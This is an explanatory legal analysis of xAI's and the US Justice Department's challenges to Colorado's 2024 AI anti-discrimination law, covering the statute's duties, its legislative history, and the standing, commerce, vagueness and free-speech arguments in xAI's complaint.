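# xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law

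## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require, and why was it already in doubt?

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block a state law on discrimination by AI systems before it was due to take effect on June 30 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The US Justice Department filed its own complaint in the case on April 24. On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Weiser had agreed to suspend enforcement because of the suit, Westword reported. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The 2024 law never took effect, but the case remains open.

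Polis signed the law, SB24-205, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence", on May 17, 2024. It made Colorado the first state with a regulatory framework for AI, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). Most of the law concerned AI software that companies use to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment.

### What the law covered

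Nearly every duty in the law depended on its definition of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined it as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disadvantages people because of a protected trait. The traits were actual or perceived age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English proficiency, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status, plus any other classification protected by state or federal law.

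"Treatment or impact" matches two ideas in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer throws out applications from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one protected group, whatever the intent. For example, a warehouse that hires only people over five feet ten will turn away far more women than men. Under federal employment law, the employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, and a rejected applicant can respond that another rule would have worked as well and excluded fewer women.

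The word "unlawful" therefore matters in Colorado's definition. Read naturally, it limits the term to treatment or effects that another law already forbids, so a difference in outcomes between groups would not be enough alone. But the legislature did not specify which unequal effects counted.

The law spelled out some exclusions. A company could use a high-risk system to test itself for bias, and private clubs kept an exemption modeled on federal civil rights law. The diversity exemption matters most to the lawsuit. It covered the offer, license or use of a high-risk system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or ...".

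The exemption applied only to AI used solely to expand a pool, which happens before anyone is chosen from it. For example, an employer could have used AI to find and invite applicants from colleges that had never sent it any. The wording does not cover adding points to the scores of applicants of one race. In the opening pages of its complaint, xAI describes the exemption as favoring discrimination intended to increase diversity, without mentioning the pool, and quotes the fuller phrase only later. The equal protection claims depend in part on what that phrase covers.

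Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person used as a basis for the decision. xAI objects that this addition makes the word "substantial" meaningless.

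The law did not cover software for narrow procedural tasks or a list of everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, and chatbots that operate under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. But a listed technology was covered if, in actual use, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

### One hiring tool, followed through the law

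Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads résumés and scores each applicant from 1 to 100, and a Denver retailer with 400 employees interviews only those who score above 70. Even if a recruiter conducts the interviews and makes the offers, the tool would have been a high-risk system, because its score is a basis for deciding who gets a chance at the job. Suppose also that the tool marks down gaps in employment, which lowers the scores of women who left work to raise children.

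Under the law, the software company is a developer, meaning a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. It had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the tool's intended and contracted uses. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct and doesn't guarantee a particular result. A careful developer might have compared men's and women's scores before release, noticed the effect of the gaps, and asked whether gaps predict job performance.

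The documentation duties were more specific. The developer had to give the retailer:

- a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- a high-level summary of the training data, and the tool's known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- an account of how it had tested the tool, examined its data sources for bias and reduced the risks it found;
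- instructions for using and monitoring the tool, and whatever else the retailer needed for its own assessment.

The developer had to summarize on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination, and it had 90 days to update that summary after a substantial modification. If its own testing showed that the tool had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to every customer it knew of. The same deadline applied if it received a credible report of discrimination from a customer. The developer could leave trade secrets out of all these disclosures.

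The retailer is the deployer, a business that uses a high-risk system, and it had more duties. It too owed reasonable care. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable given its size and a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It also had to complete an impact assessment, which would have described the tool's purpose, the data it used and the scores it produced, how well it performed, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and how the retailer would monitor the tool. The retailer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the tool.

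The retailer also had to tell the applicant, before any decision, that it was using an AI system to make the decision or as a substantial factor in it, and describe the system in plain language. If it rejected her, it had to give her the principal reasons, including how and how much the score had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. She could correct wrong data, such as an employment gap that existed only because the software had misread a date. She could also appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the retailer found that the tool had discriminated against women, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

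The law set no target for men's and women's scores and no numerical threshold at which a difference between them became a risk to report. Both companies would have had to judge that for themselves or wait for the attorney general to write rules.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need the risk program, the impact assessments or a public statement if they did not train the tool on their own data, kept to its disclosed uses and made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. They still had to use reasonable care and give consumers notice, an explanation and an appeal. The exemption did not cover small developers. The law also treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithmic discrimination, and banks if their regulators examined them under equivalent rules.

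Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to tell them they were dealing with AI, whether or not the system was high-risk, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious. The legislature also included a clause providing that the law imposed no obligation that adversely affected First Amendment rights.

### Enforcement, and the tests a court applies

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's general consumer protection statute, which sets the penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, as xAI's complaint notes. SB24-205 itself does not specify an amount. The rejected applicant could not have sued under the new law, but she would have kept her rights under older discrimination laws.

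Two provisions softened enforcement. A company that met the law's specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise with other evidence. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

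xAI asked for a declaration that the law was unconstitutional and for preliminary and permanent injunctions against enforcement. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks enforcement while a case is still going on. The challenger has to show that it will probably win and that it faces harm which a later judgment could not repair. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

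A challenger's chance of winning depends heavily on how closely the court examines the law. Judges review most laws under a lenient test called rational basis, which a law passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Laws that classify people by sex face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is substantially related to an important aim. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and courts apply it to laws that classify people by race and to most laws that regulate speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it goes no further than the interest requires. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so lawyers in constitutional cases spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies.

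### A quick passage and a reluctant signature

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. He had worked with a Connecticut state senator, James Maroney, on matching bills that other states or Congress could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Maroney's bill. Rodriguez then had to drop his bill or proceed without Connecticut, according to The Sum & Substance, in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He went ahead, although the Polis administration and others urged him to settle for a task force. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 7, and the House passed it 41 to 22.

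Business groups objected to the bill's breadth and the speed of its passage. On May 7 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis for a veto, arguing that the legislature had rushed the bill through before anyone analyzed what gaps existing law left. The Colorado Technology Association, in a letter it shared with The Colorado Sun (2024), warned that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also expected many appeals, because rejected applicants would have no way of knowing whether discrimination lay behind a decision and could contest any decision they disliked. Route Fifty reported that Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, feared that a customer might misuse a general-purpose model on loan applications or résumés and then hold his company liable.

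Polis signed the law anyway, "with reservations". He wrote to legislators that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent". He urged them to reexamine that idea before the law took effect, which was then scheduled for February 1, 2026. He also criticized the law's "complex compliance regime" and said he would rather have a federal policy than a patchwork of state ones.

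Weiser's first public position was more favorable. During the bill's passage, his office testified that it contained too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance. On June 4 he praised the law as a new standard for governing AI, in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release from the website of Manny Rutinel, a House sponsor. Nine days later he, Polis and Rodriguez signed a joint letter announcing a plan to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024).

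The three men reported that Colorado businesses feared prohibitive costs from a broad definition of AI combined with mandatory advance disclosure. They proposed to narrow the definition to the riskiest systems, to place the burden on developers instead of smaller companies that merely use someone else's software, and to have the attorney general investigate after the fact instead of requiring disclosure beforehand. They also wanted to "make clear" that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general. This was a substantial change, because the enacted text required the retailer in the example to hear the applicant's appeal itself. The letter's last item was a general promise to look for other ways to welcome innovation, especially at early-stage companies.

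### The supporters' case

The law's defenders argued that people seldom know when software has judged them. Thirteen labor, civil rights and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, made this point in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, sent in December 2024 ahead of the expected revisions. The groups argued that companies have good reasons to hide these systems, because workers and customers dislike them, regulators might take an interest, and some of the tools do not work. An applicant who does not know that a program scored her cannot complain about it. The coalition therefore wanted to keep direct notice before the decision and an appeal to a human decision-maker, both of which the June letter had proposed to cut back.

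The same reasoning explains the broad definition of a substantial factor. The coalition opposed suggestions that the law cover only AI that is the "controlling factor" in a decision, and pointed to New York City's ordinance on hiring software, which applies only to tools that effectively replace or dominate human judgment. Employers there decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and they can always claim that a manager makes the final decision, even if the manager approves whatever the software ranks highest. According to the coalition, researchers found that companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance. This is good evidence against letting companies classify themselves, but weaker evidence that Colorado's version would have worked, since the coalition also blamed New York's poor enforcement and thought Colorado's enforcement was too weak as well.

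Another reason for the law was that a biased system can harm far more people than a prejudiced recruiter can. The coalition noted that one such system could violate the rights of thousands or millions. Rutinel said the aim was to keep "hidden and powerful algorithms" from carrying past discrimination into the future. When Polis signed the law's replacement in 2026, Senate President James Coleman told CBS News that he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing back, then applied again two weeks later as James and got it. He did not want technology to treat applicants the same way.

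The coalition also rejected Polis's premise about intent, arguing that the Supreme Court had dropped any intent requirement fifty years earlier. That is true for employment statutes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Court held that federal law prohibits neutral job requirements that exclude Black workers without a business need, whatever the employer's motive. Polis left out this well-established part of discrimination law. But the coalition put its point too broadly, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does require intent.

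Few of these supporters thought the law was strong. They wanted to ban discriminatory systems outright, because a duty of care might excuse a company that had been careful but still discriminated. They also wanted individuals and local district attorneys to be able to sue, a threshold below 50 employees for the small-business exception, and no exemption for trade secrets. Their slides on loopholes also included the clause protecting First Amendment rights. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the bill was about as good as he could hope for, since it "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday, an HR tech company, said it had engaged with legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. It still congratulated Polis on the bill.

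### Two years of failed repairs

The legislature changed nothing of substance, with one side asking for less regulation and the other for more. Axios reported in *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024) that Rodriguez defended the law at a national conference of state legislators in August 2024 and agreed to explore changes. He introduced SB25-318 in the 2025 session, then moved to kill it two days before the session ended, according to Complete Colorado (2025), a free-market think tank's news site. On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature to delay the 2024 law until January 2027. Weiser told a Senate committee the same day that Rodriguez's bill was inadequate to deal with the law's "unintended and problematic consequences", and recommended delay if legislators could not fix them in time (*Attorney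 General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025).

They could not, and Weiser grew blunter. "This bill is really problematic, it needs to be fixed," he told a conference on August 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

Polis called a special session for later that month, in part to address the law. Representative Brianna Titone, another 2024 sponsor, asked why the burden lay on the businesses using AI when developers "have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does", as MultiState reported in *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law*. She backed a bill that would have shifted the burden to developers. Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican, preferred a bipartisan House bill focused on disclosure, which she thought industry could accept. Industry and consumer groups lobbied hard on both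 bills.

As introduced, SB25B-004 would have replaced the 2024 provisions with transparency rules for "algorithmic decision systems," according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The final fiscal note from the Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004* (2025), confirms that the version that passed moved the start of the 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but didn't change its duties. Polis signed the bill on August 28, 2025.

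He convened another working group that October. President Trump singled out the law in an executive order in December, and in March 2026 the working group published a draft replacement. When xAI sued on April 9, no legislator had introduced the draft, the legislative session had about a month left, and the law was due to take effect in less than twelve weeks.

xAI made heavy use of this history, telling the court that Polis and Weiser had repeatedly acknowledged the law to be "fundamentally flawed". The record does show that the governor and the official who would enforce the law thought it too broad, too costly for business and in need of repair. In none of the statements that xAI quotes, though, did either man concede that it violated the Constitution. Weiser also opposed federal efforts to stop states from legislating on AI. When a state passes a problematic law, Weiser argued in *Attorney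 General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, the answer is to improve it.

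## Does the law cover Grok, reach beyond Colorado and say clearly what it demands?

xAI filed a 75-page complaint in the US District Court for the District of Colorado and asked for an order protecting only itself from enforcement. It sued as a developer. It told the court that it is not a deployer, so the notices and appeals that an employer would have owed a job applicant are not at issue. The complaint has six counts:

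- Count I: the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violates the First Amendment, because it controls speech according to its content and viewpoint.
- Count II: the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak.
- Count III: Colorado is regulating conduct that takes place entirely in other states.
- Count IV: the law burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits Colorado.
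- Count V: the law is too vague to satisfy due process.
- Count VI: the diversity exemption violates the Equal Protection Clause.

Counts III, IV and V concern how far the law reached and how clearly the legislature wrote it. xAI had to show that the law applied to it before a court could consider any of the six counts.

### Whether the law covered Grok

Federal courts hear a challenge only from someone the law injures or threatens, a requirement called standing. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), xAI could sue before being fined if the law arguably forbade what it planned to do and it faced a credible threat of enforcement. xAI therefore had a reason to insist that its own product was "high-risk", which a company would normally deny.

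xAI argues that Grok qualifies because people use it to make consequential decisions or rely on it in making them. Recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés, it says, mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting, and health care providers can use it to help review medical images. Its account of actual use is less specific. It reports that businesses in health care and legal services use Grok "to assist in decision-making in vital areas", and that it helps financial firms automate a process that determines whether consumers get refunds. It expected to add customers in lending, insurance and housing. It says it has customers in Colorado, but does not identify one that uses Grok for a consequential decision.

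xAI's contracts complicate the picture. The consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective the day after xAI sued, forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" about people, such as those on credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal or medical matters. This is close to Colorado's own list. xAI quotes the ban in its complaint and then points out that its enterprise terms do not expressly include one. The enterprise version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on May 12, indeed has no such clause and tells customers to follow the company's acceptable use policy. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) did not have one either.

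The ban matters because the developer's duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". If a landlord used the consumer app to pick tenants, against xAI's rules, that use would have been neither intended nor contracted. The duty could have applied if a hospital had bought Grok to help with treatment decisions. xAI's claim to be covered therefore depends mainly on its business customers.

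Those customers now face the ban too. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI) now provides Grok, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, applies the clause to businesses as well as consumers. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, makes that policy part of the contract. This does not affect any standing xAI had in April, because courts judge standing as of the day a plaintiff sues.

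The ban also might not have kept Grok outside the 2024 law. It concerns automated decisions, but the law also covered human decisions in which an AI system's output was a substantial factor. A recruiter who read Grok's ranking of applicants and made her own choice might have complied with the policy and still used a high-risk system. The ban appears in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so a customer could also argue that it covers only unlawful decisions.

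The law also excluded chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, which might have covered Grok. xAI's 2025 policy prohibited harming people but did not mention discriminatory content. More importantly, the exclusion did not apply to any tool that met the definition of a high-risk system, so it protected almost only tools that were already outside the law. It might have reassured a shop whose chatbot gives out opening hours, but it would not have helped a hospital that used Grok to decide who sees a specialist.

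xAI probably had standing. "Arguably" is a low bar, and Weiser, who alone could enforce the law, had not promised to leave the company alone. But xAI made its case by telling the court that it does business in Colorado and that the law covers Grok. Both statements make the later counts harder to win.

### A patient treated outside Colorado

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly targets protectionism, such as a tax that falls only on goods from other states. In Count III, xAI accuses Colorado of regulating what companies do in other states, not of protectionism. It also draws on the Due Process Clause, the Tenth Amendment and the equal sovereignty of the states.

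xAI gives the example of a health care company that has no office in Colorado and is neither incorporated nor headquartered there. The company buys Grok from xAI, which is incorporated in Nevada and built Grok in California. A Colorado resident then visits one of the company's clinics in another state, and the clinic uses Grok in a medical decision about her. Suppose that the clinic is in Utah, and that Grok recommends against referring her to a specialist.

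Read literally, the law's definitions reached this far. A "consumer" was any Colorado resident, even one who was out of state at the time, and a decision could be "consequential" wherever it was made. But xAI overstates its case when it argues that one medical decision made with Grok would expose it to liability, however unforeseeable the discrimination was. The law required xAI only to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks, and careful testing and correction would have met that duty, whatever the clinic decided.

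The law applied only to deployers and developers doing business in Colorado, so the clinic might have owed the patient nothing under it. In that case the clinic would not have needed an impact assessment, and xAI would not have owed it the documentation that developers had to give deployers. xAI says it does business in Colorado, citing its customers and many registered users there. A developer with no Colorado business was outside the law, even if Coloradans came across its product elsewhere.

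The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very tight pens. Most pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers there had to change their barns or give up the California market. The producers wanted a rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, and all nine justices refused to adopt one. The ruling defeats part of Count III. xAI complains that Colorado regulates systems "developed entirely outside of Colorado", but most of the pigs in *Ross* were also raised outside California. If a Denver hospital uses Grok on a Denver patient, Colorado can set conditions on that use even though xAI built the model in California.

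xAI relies on a footnote in *Ross*. The Court there distinguished an Illinois takeover law from an earlier case, which "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". The clinic example fits the first part of that description. Selling pork in California is a transaction inside California, whereas treating a patient in Utah takes place outside Colorado. The second part is a problem for xAI, which has a connection to Colorado and had to plead one in order to count as a developer. Its lack of a Colorado office does not settle the matter. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court let a state make online retailers collect its sales tax even if they had no premises there.

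xAI has better support for its complaint about the transaction itself. In *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), a federal appeals court objected to a Minnesota law that covered bullion traders' dealings with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), the Supreme Court did not let Texas apply its law to an insurance contract made in Mexico, on a boat in Mexican waters, merely because the man claiming the money had his permanent home in Texas. xAI also cites *Watson v. Employers Liability Assurance Corp.* (1954) for the principle that a state cannot control activities wholly beyond its borders. The Court actually upheld Louisiana's law in that case, but the injury had happened in Louisiana. On these precedents, the patient's Colorado address is a weak reason to apply Colorado law to her treatment in Utah.

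Even if a court had agreed with xAI about the clinic, it would not have had to block the law in Denver. It could have barred Weiser from enforcing the law over decisions made outside Colorado, or read the law as limited to decisions in Colorado, since courts generally presume that a legislature means to regulate its own territory. The clinic example is a good argument for narrowing the law but a weak one against its ordinary uses.

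xAI makes the same objection to the rule that businesses tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, which would have protected a Coloradan on vacation in Utah. The practical burden would have been slight. The rule did not apply where the AI was obvious, and most people who open the Grok app know what it is.

### Burdens and benefits

Count IV rests on a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, courts uphold a law that treats local and outside companies alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where they came from, which would have required the grower to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court found Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation too slight to justify that cost. Federal courts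 in Colorado consider four factors: the local benefits, the burden on interstate commerce, whether that burden is clearly excessive, and whether the state could achieve its aims equally well with less effect on interstate commerce.

xAI argues that the law would burden it by forcing it to change Grok for the whole country and perhaps retrain it, which would take "significant economic and engineering investment", but it gives no figure. It also cites research on a method that looks cheaper, reducing bias with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives with every query. A developer could supply a special system prompt to a customer that makes decisions about Coloradans without retraining the model, though the prompt might not reduce bias enough to amount to reasonable care.

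The burden also depends on the ambiguous words "when deployed" in the definition of a high-risk system. If one hospital's use made Grok high-risk everywhere, xAI's fear of a nationwide redesign is plausible. If Grok was high-risk only for customers who used it that way, xAI could have limited most of the compliance work to those customers.

xAI calls the law's benefits speculative, because the legislature made no findings and cited no evidence that AI systems discriminate. That is a real weakness in a law this broad, although *Pike* does not require a legislature to publish findings. Elsewhere in the complaint, xAI itself cites lawsuits that accuse AI systems of discriminating in hiring, insurance claims and tenant screening.

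xAI also argues that existing statutes already address the problem, but it describes them in two ways. In Count IV, it says they prohibit "discriminatory outcomes". In Counts I and VI, it says much the same statutes prohibit intentional discrimination, and it faults Colorado for going further. The first description is more accurate for employment and housing, where federal law also prohibits some unintended discriminatory effects. But if that description is right, the 2024 law departed less from existing law than xAI contends in the rest of its complaint.

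To show that the burden is excessive, xAI cites AI's importance to the economy and national security, and quotes White House warnings about a patchwork of state laws. These are arguments for a federal law, which Congress had not passed when xAI sued. xAI's best precedent is *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), in which the federal appeals court whose decisions bind judges in Colorado kept New Mexico from enforcing a law on online material harmful to minors, partly because the internet needs consistent national rules. But someone who published a web page in 1999 had little way to keep New Mexicans from reading it, whereas xAI signs contracts with its business customers, and a customer such as a clinic usually knows where its patients live.

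xAI points to Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws as a less burdensome alternative. Those laws mainly help people who already suspect discrimination, but the 2024 law's supporters had argued that applicants rarely know when software has scored them. The draft that Polis's working group published in March 2026 was a better candidate, because it dropped the duty to mitigate discrimination and narrowed developers' disclosures. xAI describes that draft in its background section but does not use it in Count IV. Colorado could have answered that the draft would have protected applicants less than the 2024 law.

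*Ross* is an obstacle here too, because the pork producers also lost their *Pike* claim. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh the treatment of pigs against money. Four thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, only a burden on companies that preferred a particular way of working. Six justices still endorsed the *Pike* test, so Count IV is not hopeless. But xAI would have needed to show harm to interstate commerce beyond its own compliance costs, and the law gave Colorado's AI companies no advantage over xAI.

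### Four disputed terms

A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech, as xAI emphasizes, and more leniently when it regulates business and carries civil penalties, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). Count V therefore depends partly on whether xAI's choices in designing Grok are speech.

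Another difficulty for xAI is that, under *Hoffman Estates*, a company whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague for others. To establish standing, xAI said outright that Grok is a high-risk system. Yet in Count V it asks when an AI system becomes a "substantial factor", the phrase that determines whether a system is high-risk. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent claims, but xAI's statement about Grok weakens its argument that the law is vague.

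xAI's real objection to "substantial factor" is that the term is too broad. Because any AI-generated content used as a basis for a decision was enough, it argues, the definition takes in "virtually all uses of AI systems". A definition that broad would at least give companies notice. xAI also never quotes the requirements that the factor assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

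Those requirements matter for one of its own examples, a judge who uses AI to list clerkship applicants' names, law schools, graduation years and grades in a spreadsheet. If the AI system only copies the information, it probably could not alter the outcome except by making a mistake. But the legislature did not make clear whether content used as a basis for a decision also had to be able to alter the outcome. Tort law would not have settled this. Courts have long asked whether negligence was a substantial factor in an injury, but they ask after the injury, whereas a developer had to classify its product in advance.

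"Reasonable care" is much easier to defend. It is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and courts apply it to drivers and manufacturers without a statutory definition. xAI calls the phrase "undefined and uncertain", but that objection would also threaten much of American law. A better version of the argument is that AI developers, unlike drivers, have no settled customs to look to. In Count II, xAI notes that researchers disagree about how to measure bias and have cataloged dozens of fairness metrics. Two careful developers could test the same model by different metrics and reach opposite conclusions. The law's presumption of reasonable care gave developers some protection, but xAI does not mention that presumption in Count V.

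xAI is on firmer ground with "historical discrimination". The legislature did not define the phrase, and xAI asks how far back a company would have to look, and whether the phrase includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. Other law offers little help. In *Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city's set-aside for minority contractors, in part because the city had relied on a general history of discrimination without identifying specific violations in its own construction industry.

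But the phrase appears only in the diversity exemption, which reduced companies' duties. A company unsure what the phrase meant could have ignored the exemption and met the ordinary duties. xAI does not claim that it wanted to sell Grok for expanding applicant pools, so the uncertainty would have done it little direct harm. The remaining danger is that an attorney general could have applied the exemption generously to companies he liked.

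xAI asks whether a single consumer's report would have been a "credible report", the kind that started the developer's 90-day deadline for disclosing risks. The law specified a report that the developer "receives from a deployer", so a complaint that a consumer sent to xAI would not have counted. xAI leaves those words out. "Credible" still calls for judgment, but companies make similar judgments under other laws. For example, federal law requires manufacturers to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect.

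The attorney general could have fixed some of these problems by issuing rules, for example by specifying acceptable ways to test for bias or whether the judge's spreadsheet counted. *Hoffman Estates* treats a company's ability to seek clarification from officials as a reason for leniency. xAI sees the power to issue rules as a danger, because one official would both interpret the law and enforce it, and it warns that he could target "his political opponents". Many agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, both write and enforce rules, and xAI gives no example of Weiser targeting opponents.

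Still, the law allowed but did not require the attorney general to write rules, and rules would have given fair notice only if he had issued them before companies had to comply. "Historical discrimination" would have been the hardest term to clarify, because he would have had to decide which groups' histories counted.

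## Does the law control what an AI model says?

In Count I, xAI argues that building an AI model is a form of speech and that Colorado would have forced it to change what it expresses through Grok. Count II challenges the disclosure duties, which xAI says would have made it speak about bias on Colorado's terms. If these speech claims succeed, Count V becomes stronger. The Justice Department's complaint rests on equal protection and mentions speech only briefly.

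### From training data to strict scrutiny

xAI starts with how companies build large language models. Engineers first choose which text to train on and which to leave out. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of that text, and the training software adjusts the numerical weights inside the model after each prediction. In fine-tuning, people write answers for the model to imitate, or rank its own answers so that training rewards the ones they prefer. The developer can then add a system prompt, and filters that check each answer before the user sees it.

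xAI argues that people make value judgments at every stage. For instance, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer about climate change and wildfires. A developer in Oklahoma City who disliked the Denver Nuggets could fine-tune a model on data that favored Shai Gilgeous-Alexander over the Nuggets' Nikola Jokić, and the model would then name Gilgeous-Alexander the best player in basketball.

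xAI quotes Grok's published system prompts as evidence of the company's own judgments. One instruction is that an answer "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated. Another is to search for sources from all sides of a controversy and to assume that opinions taken from the media are biased. xAI contrasts Grok with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square or gives the Chinese government's position, and with Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of the 1940s as people of color.

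These examples show that a developer can build a viewpoint into a model, but some differences between models have more ordinary causes. xAI reports that a blogger told several chatbots that a gas station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get gas for a car. Grok answered "Drive" and the others answered "Walk", which xAI attributes to "some form of eco-bias". More likely, the other models failed to account for the car needing to be at the pump. Models pick up many tendencies from their training data that nobody at the company chose. Count I has to cover those tendencies too, because few developers set out to build a tool that discriminates.

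xAI then argues that the duty of care would have forced it to revise its choices. It says compliance would have meant "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" Grok, for example by reweighting the training data or adding guardrails, and it cites research on methods of reducing bias. The legislature clearly expected some changes, since it required developers to document the steps they had taken against discrimination. But a special system prompt for employers would leave the public chatbot answering as before.

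To get strict scrutiny, xAI has to show that Colorado regulated speech because of its content. The company points out that the law did not apply when Grok wrote about protein folding or computer code, but imposed a duty when Grok produced content for decisions about jobs, credit or housing. xAI adds that the attorney general would have had to examine Grok's output to find a violation. The second point is weak because the Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. The first point also weakens xAI's case, because the same sentence from Grok could be subject to the duty or free of it, depending on whether someone used it to make a decision about a person.

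xAI goes further and accuses Colorado of viewpoint discrimination, which means favoring one side of a debate and which courts treat as worse than regulating a subject. It bases the charge on the diversity exemption. In its view, Colorado targeted only "the wrong kind of disparate impact" and allowed the kind that increases diversity.

But the exemption depended on what a company used a tool for, not on its opinions. A firm that disliked diversity programs could have used the exemption to find more applicants, and one that championed them would still have violated the law if it carelessly sold a résumé tool that unlawfully marked down women. xAI's better complaint is that the legislature let one favored purpose excuse what it otherwise prohibited, but that concerns equal treatment more than speech. A court that agreed could also have struck out only the exemption, leaving xAI with the same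 duty of care.

If strict scrutiny applied, xAI argues, the law would fail because it covered both too much and too little. In its view, the law reached unintended disparities and uses as remote from a hiring decision as drafting interview questions, while the exemption permitted some of the unequal treatment that Colorado claimed to oppose. xAI adds that the state could have relied on older anti-discrimination statutes. Colorado's interest would be strong, since the Supreme Court found in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984) that ending discrimination against women is a compelling interest, but the law's breadth would be much harder to defend.

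### What the precedents protect

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that games communicate ideas as books do, and that the basic principles of free speech do not change with each new medium. xAI uses the case to argue that judges should not give AI less protection because it is new. But people write a game's plot and dialogue, whereas no one at xAI writes Grok's answers.

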